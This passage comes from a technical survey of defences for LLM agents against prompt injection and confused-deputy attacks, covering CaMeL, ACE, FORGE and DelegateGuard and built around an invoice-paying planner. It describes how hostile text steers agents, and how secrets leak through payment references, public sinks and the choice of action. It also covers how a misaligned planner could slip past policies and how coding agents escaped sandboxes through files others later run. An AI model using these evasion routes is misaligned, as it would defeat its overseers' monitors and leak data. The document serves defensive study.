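| Customer names the billing file | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Program copies the attacker's value | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |
| Attacker's value decides a branch | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped |

Rajani and colleagues prove that full tracking prevents every confused-deputy attack in their language without restricting the code or the starting memory. However, it adds work while the program runs and prevents some harmless programs from running. For example, it can stop the line that sets h even when there is no attacker, only because a is less trusted than h.

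This would be a serious problem for the invoice firm, because the amount on a bill comes from the supplier and a strict system would block it from determining a payment. A language model makes the problem worse because any part of its output may depend on any part of its input. Once the planner had read one invoice, the system would have to treat all the planner's later proposals as influenced by that supplier. Agent systems that track provenance therefore usually separate the model that plans from the one that reads untrusted text.

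### Is an overseer who approves a bad proposal confused?

Many systems are supposed to let people influence things they cannot change directly. A customer who submits a longer program to the compiler may have to pay more, so the customer's file should affect the bill. Rajani and colleagues allow for this through endorsement, in which a programmer marks a block of code as intended to act on someone else's behalf and the definition leaves that block out of the test. In their version of the compiler, they endorse the block that calculates the bill but not the block that writes the compiled program. The test therefore allows the customer to influence the bill but still detects the attack on the billing file.

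An overseer who approves proposals resembles an endorsed block. Suppose a manager at the invoice firm reviews payments above €500, and the planner persuades her to approve €900 for an invented repair. The payment depends on what the planner wrote, and the planner could not have made it alone, so without an endorsement it would be a confused-deputy attack. But the manager's job is to act on the planner's proposals. If the firm therefore treats her approval as an endorsement, the definition no longer counts the payment as an attack.

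She wrongly believed that the repair had happened, but she is not a confused deputy. She knew whom she was paying and how much, and she meant to use her authority for that payment.

However, she is a confused deputy if her approval causes something she did not agree to, even if she read everything on the screen carefully. For example, if the executor overwrites the supplier list with the receipt for a genuine repair, the planner has used her approval to change a file she never meant to touch. She is also a confused deputy if her screen shows one supplier's name and the executor pays another's account.

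The firm can prevent this second kind of failure by showing her the exact account, amount and files, and making her approval valid only for those. To prevent the €900 mistake, it has to give her evidence that the repair took place.

Endorsement does not test whether the overseer makes good decisions. It exempts a manager who approves every proposal without reading it just as it exempts one who checks each repair in person. A system could therefore be formally free from confused-deputy attacks and still make payments outside A, the set of effects the overseer authorised. The firm can reduce this risk by endorsing as little as possible, as Rajani and colleagues do when they exempt only the step that calculates the bill.

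## Keeping a planner from untrusted data and keeping it from powers

A firm can restrict its invoice planner in two ways. It can hide the text of the invoices, which protects a planner the firm trusts from being steered by a supplier's hostile text. Or it can let the planner read everything but require every proposal to pass a monitor, which protects the firm from a planner it may not trust. A system can do both, but evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does.

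Some defences against prompt injection train a model to resist hostile text or use a classifier to detect it. Others enforce fixed rules in software, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) finds that these deterministic defences all try to keep the agent from basing decisions on untrusted data. Several hide the text from the planner, as in the first design. *PlanGuard* (2026) also uses an isolated planner, which sees only the user's instruction, and software compares the agent's later tool calls with the planner's plan. The usual threat model assumes that the planner itself can be trusted. *ATrust* (2026), for example, assumes that the provider, the user and the outside services are all benign, and that the attacker controls only data stored on those services.

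*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends the second design. It advises developers to treat the model as an "untrusted planner" and to put policies and isolation between its proposals and their effects. KAIJU's gate works this way.

### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the pattern that many of the shielding systems build on. He assumed that nobody could reliably stop an LLM from following instructions in text it reads, so he divided the work between a privileged model, which takes the user's request and has the tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes values between them.

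Suppose a user wants a summary of her latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2, and the privileged model requests that $VAR2 be displayed. A hostile line in the email can corrupt the summary, but the privileged model never receives either. The controller may give the privileged model the quarantined model's answer only if the controller can check that answer, for instance when it must be one of a few fixed categories.

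Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model would undo it. It also doesn't protect the values used in a correct action. If the planner correctly decides to pay a bill and has the quarantined model find the account number in a PDF, a forged note in that PDF can send the money to a fraudster's account.

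### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, addresses this weakness with a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". CaMeL stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", but its capabilities are labels on data, not the unforgeable references of Dennis and Van Horn.

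Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL works. Applied to a request to pay the stationery bill, the steps would be:

1. The planner sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but no invoices. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
bill = read_file("stationery.pdf")
details = ask_quarantined("Find the account and amount", bill)
send_payment(details.account, details.amount)
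```

2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It keeps the bill in a variable whose contents the planner never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the bill and returns an account number and an amount in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the parties who may read it. It also tracks which values depend on which others, so it knows that the account and the amount both came from the PDF.
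5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

A policy that accepts payees only from trusted sources would block this payment. If the program looked up the stationer's account in the firm's supplier list, the policy would allow the payee, and only the amount would come from the PDF. The firm would then have to accept amounts from suppliers' documents or have someone enter each one separately.

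*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the protection that isolation provides and the protection that the policy provides. Isolation provides control-flow integrity, which means untrusted data can select among the plan's existing branches but cannot add a new one. The policy limits what data may go into each call.

Isolating the planner from untrusted data rules out some useful tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the dual-LLM pattern cannot handle a task whose steps are specified in that data, such as a request to do whatever the landlord's email asks.

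### What the isolation buys and what the policy costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tests with its policy switched off and then on. The tests combine 16 tasks with nine attacks. Garby and colleagues also ran each task three times without an attack. Some of the attacked runs did not finish.

| Model and setting | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks in finished runs |
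|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, isolation only | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, isolation and policy | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, isolation only | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, isolation and policy | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The policy stopped the last few attacks but cut the number of completed tasks nearly in half. Isolation does so well here partly because 97 of the 144 combinations need a tool call that no sensible plan for the user's task would include. In the other 47, the plan already makes calls that the attack could use, and isolation offers much less protection. Yet only 3 of 282 such attacks succeeded without the policy, which suggests the attacks were weak. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in their version of AgentDojo without CaMeL. The policy may therefore help more against a determined attacker than this table suggests.

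Garby and colleagues recount that two injections succeeded in the original evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to follow a document's payment instructions, a case that CaMeL's threat model excludes. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, which met the benchmark's test for a successful attack.

Even without a policy, CaMeL makes agents less useful, because the planner has to write code that handles results it has not seen. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4 points, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

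They also found that a team of agents can be insecure even when every member runs CaMeL. In their example, one agent reads a database of job applicants in which someone has planted an instruction, an orchestrator has the data summarised, and a third agent sends the summary to a colleague on Slack. The first two agents keep to their plans because neither planner sees the data. But the orchestrator puts the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planner treats the whole request as a trusted instruction and also plans an email to an outsider.

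Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across the five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

Garby and colleagues studied CaMeL's interpreter and also found gaps in its tracking. The interpreter marks a variable as secret only if the program takes the branch that changes it. A program can therefore reveal that a bank balance is high by leaving a public variable unchanged, because the variable stays marked as public. The other gap is outside the interpreter. When a run fails, ordinary code starts a new attempt without the earlier tags, although the planner may have learned something from the error. One refusal reveals a single bit, but enough attempts could reveal a whole secret. Debenedetti and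 colleagues acknowledge that retries depend on earlier data, and they censor the error messages, which reduces the leak but doesn't guarantee that it is gone.

Refusals can also leak private data to outsiders. Dongol proves that an attacker who sees refused requests with their arguments can learn such data, but that seeing only the name of the refused tool is harmless.

A planner that has read nothing hostile has little reason to write a program that exploits the skipped branch, though it might have a reason if it is misaligned.

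### ACE and untrusted apps

CaMeL assumes that tools do what their descriptions promise, as *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes. *ACE*, which Li, Mallick and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, drops that assumption. It considers a user who has installed apps from several companies, one of them malicious.

In their example, two apps calculate taxi fares. QuickRide's description contains an instruction to leave its competitor, MetroHail, out of the plan. In an earlier system, IsolateGPT, the planner read the descriptions and followed the instruction, so the user saw only QuickRide's fare.

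ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute) prevents this by splitting the work into two planning phases and an execution phase. First, an abstract planner receives only the user's request, not the list of installed apps. It therefore writes a program that uses made-up apps, such as a "fare calculator". A second model then matches each made-up app with installed ones. It evaluates each pair separately, so one app's description cannot stop another app from being matched. Before anything runs, ordinary code checks where the program would send data and rejects, for instance, a plan that passes bank details to an email app cleared only for personal data. Finally, each app runs in its own container with only the privileges it needs.

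On InjecAgent's 1,054 cases, ACE never ran the attacker's app, whichever model Li and colleagues used. It ran the app the user needed in 60.2% to 85.3% of cases, depending on the models, but this benchmark does not check whether the answer was correct. On a harder test, with questions about a database and 17 tools, ACE reached the correct result in 85.7% of cases with GPT-4.1 and 81.0% with GPT-4o. The pairwise matching is expensive when there are many apps. With GPT-4o, a request cost about $0.01 with one tool installed and $0.55 with 26.

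ACE's protection against QuickRide depends on keeping information about QuickRide from the planner. Li and colleagues call the abstract planner the "most privileged and trusted component" of the system.

### FORGE and the origin of each argument

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption. Its system, FORGE, lets the agent read untrusted text and assumes the agent may attempt anything. A monitor outside the agent checks each action before it takes effect.

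FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which others. It links each model output to every message in the model's history. The policy is a set of rules in Datalog, a logic language in which every query about a finite set of facts has a definite answer. One rule blocks any message to an outsider that both untrusted text and secret data may have influenced.

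A stricter rule could block every consequential action after the agent has read something untrusted, but it would stop the invoice planner at the first PDF. Palumbo and colleagues therefore wrote a policy that examines individual arguments:

- **Destination:** Once untrusted text has influenced an action, any address or account it sends to must appear in the user's request or another trusted source.
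- **Kind of effect:** The user must have asked for this kind of effect, such as a deletion.
- **Target:** The particular thing affected must come from the user or the operator's records, or fit a criterion the user gave.

If a user asks an agent to delete the largest file, the monitor finds the largest file in the file listing and refuses the deletion if the agent chose a different one. It also refuses if any other listing the agent has read has a different largest file. Otherwise the agent could delete the largest file, list the folder again and delete the new largest one.

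Palumbo and colleagues compared this policy with the stricter kind from an earlier system, FIDES. They tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo and repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| With the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
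| With the argument policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |

With argument checking, the agent completed almost twice as many tasks as under the FIDES policy, with about the same security. It still completed about a quarter fewer tasks than with no monitor. AgentDojo counts as successful some attempts that FORGE blocked. Excluding those, 10 of 4,745 attacks succeeded against the argument policy. In all ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its written answer, which FORGE does not check.

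Without the repeated request, three attacks got the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. The user wanted a hotel there on those dates, but had set a maximum price and asked for the best rating. The policy had no rule for either condition. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only what the policy forbids. The guarantee also requires FORGE to intercept every relevant action and accurately record what influenced it.

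### If the planner writes a bad plan

Suppose nobody has planted anything in the invoices, but the planner itself writes a plan that harms the firm. The designs differ in what could stop that plan.

| Design | What could stop the plan |
|---|---|
| Dual-LLM pattern | Nothing, because the controller runs what the privileged model requests |
| CaMeL without a policy | Nothing, because the interpreter follows the plan faithfully |
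| CaMeL with a policy | The policy's check on each tool call |
| ACE | The check on data flows and the limits on each app |
| FORGE | The policy's check on each intercepted action |

A planner can write a bad plan without ill intent. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs of CaMeL without a policy, the planner wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. This gave whoever wrote the file the control that isolation was supposed to deny them, and both attacks succeeded. Garby and colleagues saw no such attack succeed with the policy on.

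Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their system, CaMeLoT, maps the program's possible paths and tests them against written rules, such as one that no plan may disconnect a computer without the incident team's approval. If a plan omits that approval, the system can reject it before any tool runs. It then sends the planner a description of the fault, and the planner tries again.

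But some policies that appear to check the planner actually rely on trusting it. One of CaMeLoT's sample rules reads:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

Under this rule, neither the recipient nor the amount of a payment may come from untrusted data. CaMeLoT treats any value the planner types into its program as trusted. That makes sense if the only danger is hostile text, since the planner has not read any. But if a misaligned planner types in a stranger's account number, the payment satisfies the rule. A rule that checks the number against the firm's supplier list, as ScopeGate does, would stop the payment.

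Garby and colleagues make a stronger claim about an agent they built in a language whose tracking they verified with the proof checker Lean. They argue that even if an attacker took over the model completely, the model's plan could act only through trusted tools, which check the labels on their arguments. Their proof does show that the language protects secrets from such a plan. But the language has the same gap. It also treats unlabelled values as trusted, so a check on labels alone would accept an account number the planner made up.

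Their agent may also endorse untrusted data, that is, mark it as acceptable for a sensitive action. Some tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, require this. Using the model Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 36 of 48 tasks with endorsement and 30 without it. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that the basic design does not prevent a planner from endorsing too freely, although the surrounding software can restrict it.

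FORGE depends less on the planner, because an account number the planner invents appears in no trusted record. But its rule on destinations applies only after untrusted data has influenced the action. A misaligned planner that sent money before opening its first invoice would escape that rule, though other rules might still catch it. An overseer who distrusts the planner could make the rule unconditional.

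Who writes the policy also matters. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) proposes an architecture in which an orchestrator produces both the plan and the policy, and a separate component approves them. A misaligned orchestrator can write a policy that permits its own plan, which leaves the approver as the only safeguard.

Hiding invoices from the planner therefore does little to shrink R(G), the set of effects that some sequence of proposals can bring about. It does make harmful sequences less likely when a supplier's text would have caused them. Having to write the whole plan in advance limits a misaligned planner somewhat, because it cannot react to results it failed to foresee. But it can write a branch for each result it expects, and it can foresee most of what a €340 bill might contain.

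## What can pass through an approved channel

A planner that reads every invoice learns what each supplier charges, and the firm would not want one supplier to see another's prices. Each payment includes a reference, a line of text that the payee sees on its bank statement, but the invoice monitor checks only the payee and the amount. The monitor would therefore allow a payment that sends the stationer the correct €340 with a rival's prices written in the reference.

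### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to someone else's program, which he called a service. If the service does its job badly, the customer has the wrong output as evidence. If it passes the data to its owner, the customer will usually see no sign of it. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and he sorted the possible routes into three kinds:

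- **Storage:** The service writes the data to a file that its owner can read later.
- **Legitimate channels:** The owner has to receive some information, such as the bill for the service, and the service can encode data in it.
- **Covert channels:** The service uses something "not intended for information transfer at all", such as its effect on the computer's speed, which another program can measure.

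Security researchers call a channel overt if it exists to carry information. The payment reference is overt, while the day the planner pays a bill is a covert channel if the supplier can read a message in it. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* points out that a malicious user who is cleared to see secret data does not need covert channels to compromise it. The invoice planner is in a similar position because it is allowed to read the prices and write to suppliers.

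Lampson's simplest remedy, forbidding the service to call any other program, is impractical. Requiring that any untrusted program the service calls also be confined is more workable. For legitimate and covert channels, he proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything the service puts into the channel. For example, the customer would calculate the bill from published prices, and the service could only accept or reject the job. Restricting only the form of the bill would still let through "a few bits or tens of bits".

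The invoice firm can easily mask the payment reference by having the executor copy the invoice number into it. Masking the email to the auditor would defeat its purpose, because somebody at the firm would then have to write it.

Covert channels are harder to mask, since the system has to make the service's visible behaviour match what the customer specified, perhaps by slowing the service down. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage but limit it. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably, while the other two kinds of channel could be closed with little effect on performance.

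### DelegateGuard

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that hand parts of a task to other agents. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent passes the formatting to a helper. The contract contains a hostile instruction for the helper to send the restrictive terms to an outside web address.

DelegateGuard represents a grant as a list of seven items:

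G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

- h is the holder, the agent that may use the grant.
- p is the purpose, such as summarising a contract.
- L is the set of labels, the kinds of data the holder may carry.
- O is the set of operations, such as reading or transmitting.
- S is the set of sinks, the destinations to which the holder may send data.
- d is the depth, which limits how many further levels of helpers can receive a grant.
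- r records whether someone has revoked the grant.

A trusted program called the adapter creates the original grant from the user's task. The software that connects to each data source assigns the labels, so an agent in this design cannot relabel a secret as harmless.

Suppose an agent hₐ proposes operation oₐ for purpose pₐ, moving data with labels Lₐ to sink sₐ. The monitor allows it under a capability c only if all six of these conditions hold:

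1. hₐ = holder(c)
2. pₐ ≼ purpose(c)
3. oₐ ∈ operations(c)
4. Lₐ ⊆ labels(c)
5. sₐ ∈ sinks(c)
6. c and every capability it descends from are still active.

The symbol ≼ means "the same as, or part of". Formatting a contract summary, for example, is part of summarising the contract.

A holder can create a grant for a helper only by attenuation. The helper's grant, marked with primes, must satisfy:

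p′ ≼ p,  L′ ⊆ L,  O′ ⊆ O,  S′ ⊆ S,  d′ < d

In the contract example, the main agent may send data to the user and to an internal store. It lets the formatting helper send data only to the user. If the main agent tries to add the outside web address to the helper's grant, the monitor blocks the grant because the main agent's own grant does not contain that address.

Revoking a capability also disables every capability that descends from it. This protects a user who cancels a task while a helper still has work queued. Every transfer the monitor allows therefore traces back to a capability the adapter issued for the user, through a chain of active grants in which none is broader than the one before it.

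### Proposition 1

Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove a limit on their own design. Suppose a monitor decides by holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and the chain of grants, and ignores both the content and the volume of a message. Suppose too that a sink s is authorised and that outsiders can see it. Then secret content can leave through s with the monitor's approval. The proof is short:

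1. Since s is authorised, the monitor allows some harmless message to s, with holder h, purpose p, operation o and labels L.
2. Replace the text of that message with the secret, and keep h, p, o, L and s the same.
3. The monitor's decision depends only on those items and the chain of grants. None of them has changed, so it allows the new message.
4. The executor sends the message, and anyone watching s can read the secret.

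The argument applies to any monitor that does not examine content, including the one that lets a rival's prices through in a payment reference.

Step 2 is the questionable one. Tran-Truong and colleagues state that the secret can be anything, but its labels must match those of the harmless message. If reliable software labels the rival's prices and the grant does not allow that label in a payment to the stationer, the monitor will refuse the payment. With perfect labels, the proposition would cover only secrets that the holder may already send to that sink.

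But a price loses its label when a language model writes it into new text. Tracking everything the model has read, as FORGE does, would block the harmless reference too. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) studies agents that may read a field, such as a customer's income bracket, but may not pass it on. Such an agent can disclose the field in the arguments of an otherwise legitimate tool call.

### Attacks that stay inside the grant

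DelegateGuard stopped all 45 attacks in its basic test and allowed all 45 harmless actions. This shows only that the code follows the design, because each attack used a power that its grant did not contain or that someone had revoked.

In most of a harder set of 26 attacks, the agent tries to misuse powers it does have. For example, it claims that a secret has no label, or leaves the secret in shared memory for another agent to forward. The attacks cover five office workflows. The legitimate sink is public in one of them, where a code reviewer who knows about an unannounced security flaw posts comments that outsiders can read.

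| Monitor | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate tasks blocked, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| List of allowed sinks | 3 | 0 |
| Label-flow control | 3 | 0 |
| Output monitor | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

All three of DelegateGuard's leaks went through the public review comment. The output monitor stopped them by blocking any message that contained a planted marker, but it also blocked private data that users had asked for. Real secrets carry no marker, so a real output monitor would probably miss some.

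Unlike the design, the test let the untrusted agents declare their own labels, which made it harsher. But correct labels would not have closed the gap, because the reviewer's grant allows information about the flaw in a review comment.

On this test DelegateGuard did no better than a plain list of allowed sinks. It did better in ten other cases, where an agent either sent the wrong kind of data to an allowed sink or acted after the user had cancelled the task. DelegateGuard refused all ten, while the list permitted them. Label-flow control restricts which data may reach a sink, but it does not record who holds a power, whether a helper's grant is narrower than its parent's, or whether someone has revoked that grant. None of these methods prevents leaks through a visible sink, so Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining capabilities with control over content.

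In three more workflows with visible sinks, 36 of 84 attacks leaked. When every legitimate sink was treated as internal, none did.

Most tests with language models used small ones. Qwen2.5-7B proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 cases, and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. Over longer conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9, all 9 in code review. Stronger models may well propose fewer leaks, but the proposition does not depend on the model. In a smaller check, two models with about 70 billion parameters also leaked only through the review comment, at rates of 13% and 20%.

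A monitor for coding agents also let secrets out through an approved channel. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, tested it with 74 attacks, assuming the attacker fully controlled the agent. A list of allowed tools let 66 succeed. Commey's monitor held 14 for a person to review and let 2 others succeed, both of which hid a secret in traffic to an approved address.

### The cost of one convenient sink

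Tran-Truong and colleagues then left the monitor unchanged and varied the original grant. None of the 45 basic attacks succeeded when the grant was limited to what each task needed. When the researchers added one outside web address for convenience, 30 succeeded. The other 15 failed only because they relied on revoked grants. Attenuation did not help, since a main agent that holds the address can pass it to any helper.

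Other mistakes did less harm. Adding extra labels or an unused operation let no attacks through, and leaving out the right to transmit blocked every harmless task. As Saltzer and Schroeder would predict, the overseer would hear about the missing right sooner than about the extra sink. Extra labels would matter more in a workflow with a public sink, where each label would let out another kind of data.

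The invoice firm could make this mistake by letting the planner update an online spreadsheet so that staff can check totals from home. If anyone with the link can open the spreadsheet, the planner can publish whatever it has read in the invoice folder. DelegateGuard's design requires the user's confirmation or an organisational rule before a grant can include a new external sink, but the person who wants the spreadsheet would probably give that confirmation.

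### Information carried by a choice

Even if the firm fixes the text of every message, the planner may still choose between acceptable actions. Suppose there are k of them, and an outsider knows what each choice stands for. One choice then conveys up to log₂ k bits. Over n tasks there are kⁿ possible sequences of choices, which convey up to n log₂ k bits. With 8 options and 50 tasks:

50 × log₂ 8 = 50 × 3 = 150 bits

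That is enough for a 128-bit encryption key but only about 18 characters of ordinary text. It is a maximum, reached only if the outsider sees every choice and shares a code with the planner. The planner cannot send anything through a choice that the task dictates.

Under the original invoice grant, the planner can pay the stationer any of 50,000 amounts, so the amount can convey up to 15.6 bits. A capability that fixes the payment at €340 removes this channel. If the planner may still pay on any of 30 days, the date can convey up to 4.9 bits. Fixing the date would remove most of those bits, but the planner could still withhold the payment. As Metere (2026) notes in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, an agent can always leak one bit by sending or not sending.

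*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which presents the FIDES system, proves that tracking labels on data can block direct flows of secrets. An observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. To prevent that, the system would have to forbid nearly every tool with publicly visible effects once the agent had read something secret, which the paper describes as too restrictive.

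An overseer can use the same arithmetic to limit an attacker's influence. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needs to know whether a bug report concerns a particular part of a program. As in the dual-LLM pattern, a quarantined model reads the report, and the agent receives only "yes", "no" or "unclear". A hostile report can still make the answer wrong, but it can convey at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits to the agent, provided the timing of the answer reveals nothing.

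They also sketch, but have not yet built, a version for outgoing information. An agent with no access to secrets writes a menu of N options, and an agent that has read the secrets picks one. The choice reveals at most log₂ N bits, but this limit fails if the options contain text derived from the secrets.

### Ways to narrow an approved channel

The obvious response to Proposition 1 is to check the content of messages. Metere's monitor scans outgoing messages and also rewrites them, because a message can look ordinary, contain no recognisable secret and still carry hidden data. In one step, another model rephrases the message under a fixed instruction, which discards the sender's choice of words. Metere tested the monitor on 15 ways of hiding data and reports that it eliminated all of them except a channel in images, which it could only limit. Someone may still find a method outside those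 15. Rephrasing also preserves meaning, so if the planner openly stated a rival's prices, they would remain in the message.

A checker has to know what each recipient may learn. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) reduces how often the checker must judge this by blocking every message to recipients known to be untrusted. An isolated checker examines only messages to recipients whose status is unknown.

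In declassification, a trusted party decides whether particular secret information may go out. In *Agent libOS* (2026), each release covers one sender, one sink and one exact message, and can be used only once. If the planner changes a word, it needs a new release. Proposition 1 does not apply because the decision depends on the content. But the trusted party may miss something hidden in the wording, and Agent libOS cannot control what the recipient does with the message. The method suits one monthly email to an auditor better than hundreds of routine messages.

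Reducing the number of visible sinks avoids the need to judge content, and it eliminated the leaks in DelegateGuard's tests. It is probably the best solution where the work allows it, as with the payment reference, but a reviewer of public code has to write where the public can read. A sink also stays internal only while its recipients keep the data to themselves, which is why Lampson wanted to confine every untrusted program the service called.

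The overseer can also reduce the volume. Eisenach and colleagues describe a private agent, with access to secret source code, that sends questions to a researcher agent with access to the internet. If the private agent's messages M always total k bytes, and S is the source code, E everything the researcher sends out and Z the public information, then:

I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ 8k bits

I(S; E | Z) measures how much E reveals about S to someone who already knows Z. The researcher can send thousands of requests without revealing more about the code than it learned from the private agent. For this limit to hold, M must have a fixed length, and the timing and number of messages must reveal nothing more. L3M does not yet enforce such a limit. Metere's monitor gives each sink an allowance that refills over time, and it delays or cancels suspicious messages when the allowance runs out.

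It is difficult to set a limit on disclosed information low enough to protect a short secret. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes an assistant that keeps a running account of how much private information its answers may reveal. The median answer used 10 nats, or about 14 bits, and a limit of 16 nats hardly affected the quality of the answers. But the test secret was a code with a million possible values, which takes only 13.8 nats to reveal. The assistant never revealed the code under the 16-nat limit, although the limit did not guarantee this. A limit of that size would protect a long customer list much better than it would protect a password.

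### Code and documents that others use later

A planner can also affect things after its task is over if it writes something that others run or rely on. Suppose the invoice planner is allowed to write files and writes a script that matches bills with orders. A clerk runs the script every morning on her own computer. The monitor approved only writing the file, but the script can now do anything the clerk can do, including things the planner could never do itself.

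Coding agents have already escaped their sandboxes this way. In most of the seven escapes Commey cites, the agent left a file in the project and a program outside the sandbox later ran it, so the agent did not have to break the sandbox itself. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of agents that write and run software, warns that the files that run may also differ from those someone approved.

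An approval record can omit much of what an approved action does, even when nobody has falsified it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, describe an approved command for installing software packages that also ran another script and wrote files. Of the 111 approval records they examined, 40 omitted at least one effect that then occurred. The number fell to 17 when they considered what each type of command usually does, and to 13 when they also read the project's settings. They concentrated on commands that can trigger further steps, so these figures do not show how often omissions occur in everyday work. Their formal result, which resembles Proposition 1, is that if two actions look the same in the record but need different decisions, no policy based only on the record can guarantee the right decision for both.

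Object capabilities are a good way to confine code. Miller and Shapiro describe a loader that creates a running program from code and a table of references. The program starts with access only to what is in the table, no matter who wrote the code. In their example, Max sells a calculator program to Cassie, who does not trust him. Max supplies only the code and Cassie supplies the references, so the calculator has no connection to Max unless she gives it one. If the calculator were already running on Max's website, she could not know what else it was connected to. The loader's guarantee covers only overt channels.

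A loader on the clerk's computer could give the matching script read access to the month's bills and orders and one place to write its results. The script could still match bills to the wrong orders, but it could not email the supplier list or make a payment.

TACIT restricts generated code in a similar way. Odersky and colleagues also put secrets in a wrapper that lets the code process them but not reveal them. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in the agent's output in 131 trials with each of two models. Without it, the models kept the secrets in 98.5% and 91.6% of trials. TACIT does not prevent wrong results or leaks through timing. In *LACUNA*, the type of a generated function lists the capabilities it will use, so the compiler can catch a function that would misuse a capability when someone calls it later.

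Another safeguard is to separate permission to write code from permission to run it. In L3M, a person can approve a build script by its exact contents, and any later edit cancels the approval. Eisenach and colleagues warn that building a program can run code, so the build needs a sandbox too. Commey's monitor requires approval earlier, when an agent tries to write a type of file that other tools are known to run.

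A loader cannot restrict what someone does after reading a document. If the planner's monthly report describes a supplier as reliable, the manager may use her own authority to add that supplier to the payment list, and the planner can then pay someone it could not pay before. The firm can require evidence from another source, such as a credit check, before anyone changes the list. A false report also stays on file, where the auditor can compare it with the delivery notes. By contrast, the rival's prices in a payment reference would look to the firm like any other payment text.

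## Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

The invoice monitor checks each payment against a €500 ceiling but doesn't track the total. If the planner pays each of the 40 listed suppliers €500 in one week, every payment passes and the planner spends €20,000. If the manager meant it to spend at most €10,000 a week, it has spent twice that, even though no single payment was wrong.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent with the same problem. Its employer requires approval for any purchase above $100 and limits spending to $250 a day. The agent makes three $90 purchases in one day, none of which needs approval, and exceeds the daily limit by $20. Financial regulators have long dealt with customers who split a large transaction into small ones, so their rules against "structuring" apply to the whole series.

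### Keeping a running total

The monitor can close this gap by remembering one number. Let s be the amount paid so far this week, a the proposed payment and L the weekly limit. The monitor allows the payment only if:

a ≤ 500 and s + a ≤ L

It then adds a to s. With L at €10,000, twenty payments of €500 pass and the next one fails.

The total has to cover the right planners and the right period. If the monitor kept a separate total for each session, a planner could start again from zero by opening a new session. Two planners with separate totals could spend €20,000 between them.

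Simultaneous requests can also get past a limit on total spending. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits when two agents each propose to transfer one more. The monitor checks both requests against a total of 9 and allows both, so the team ends the day at 11. A slow approval can have the same effect, because other payments may use up the money while a manager decides. The monitor can either check again just before paying or set the money aside when it first checks. *ToolFence* does the latter, checking the total and reserving the money in one indivisible step.

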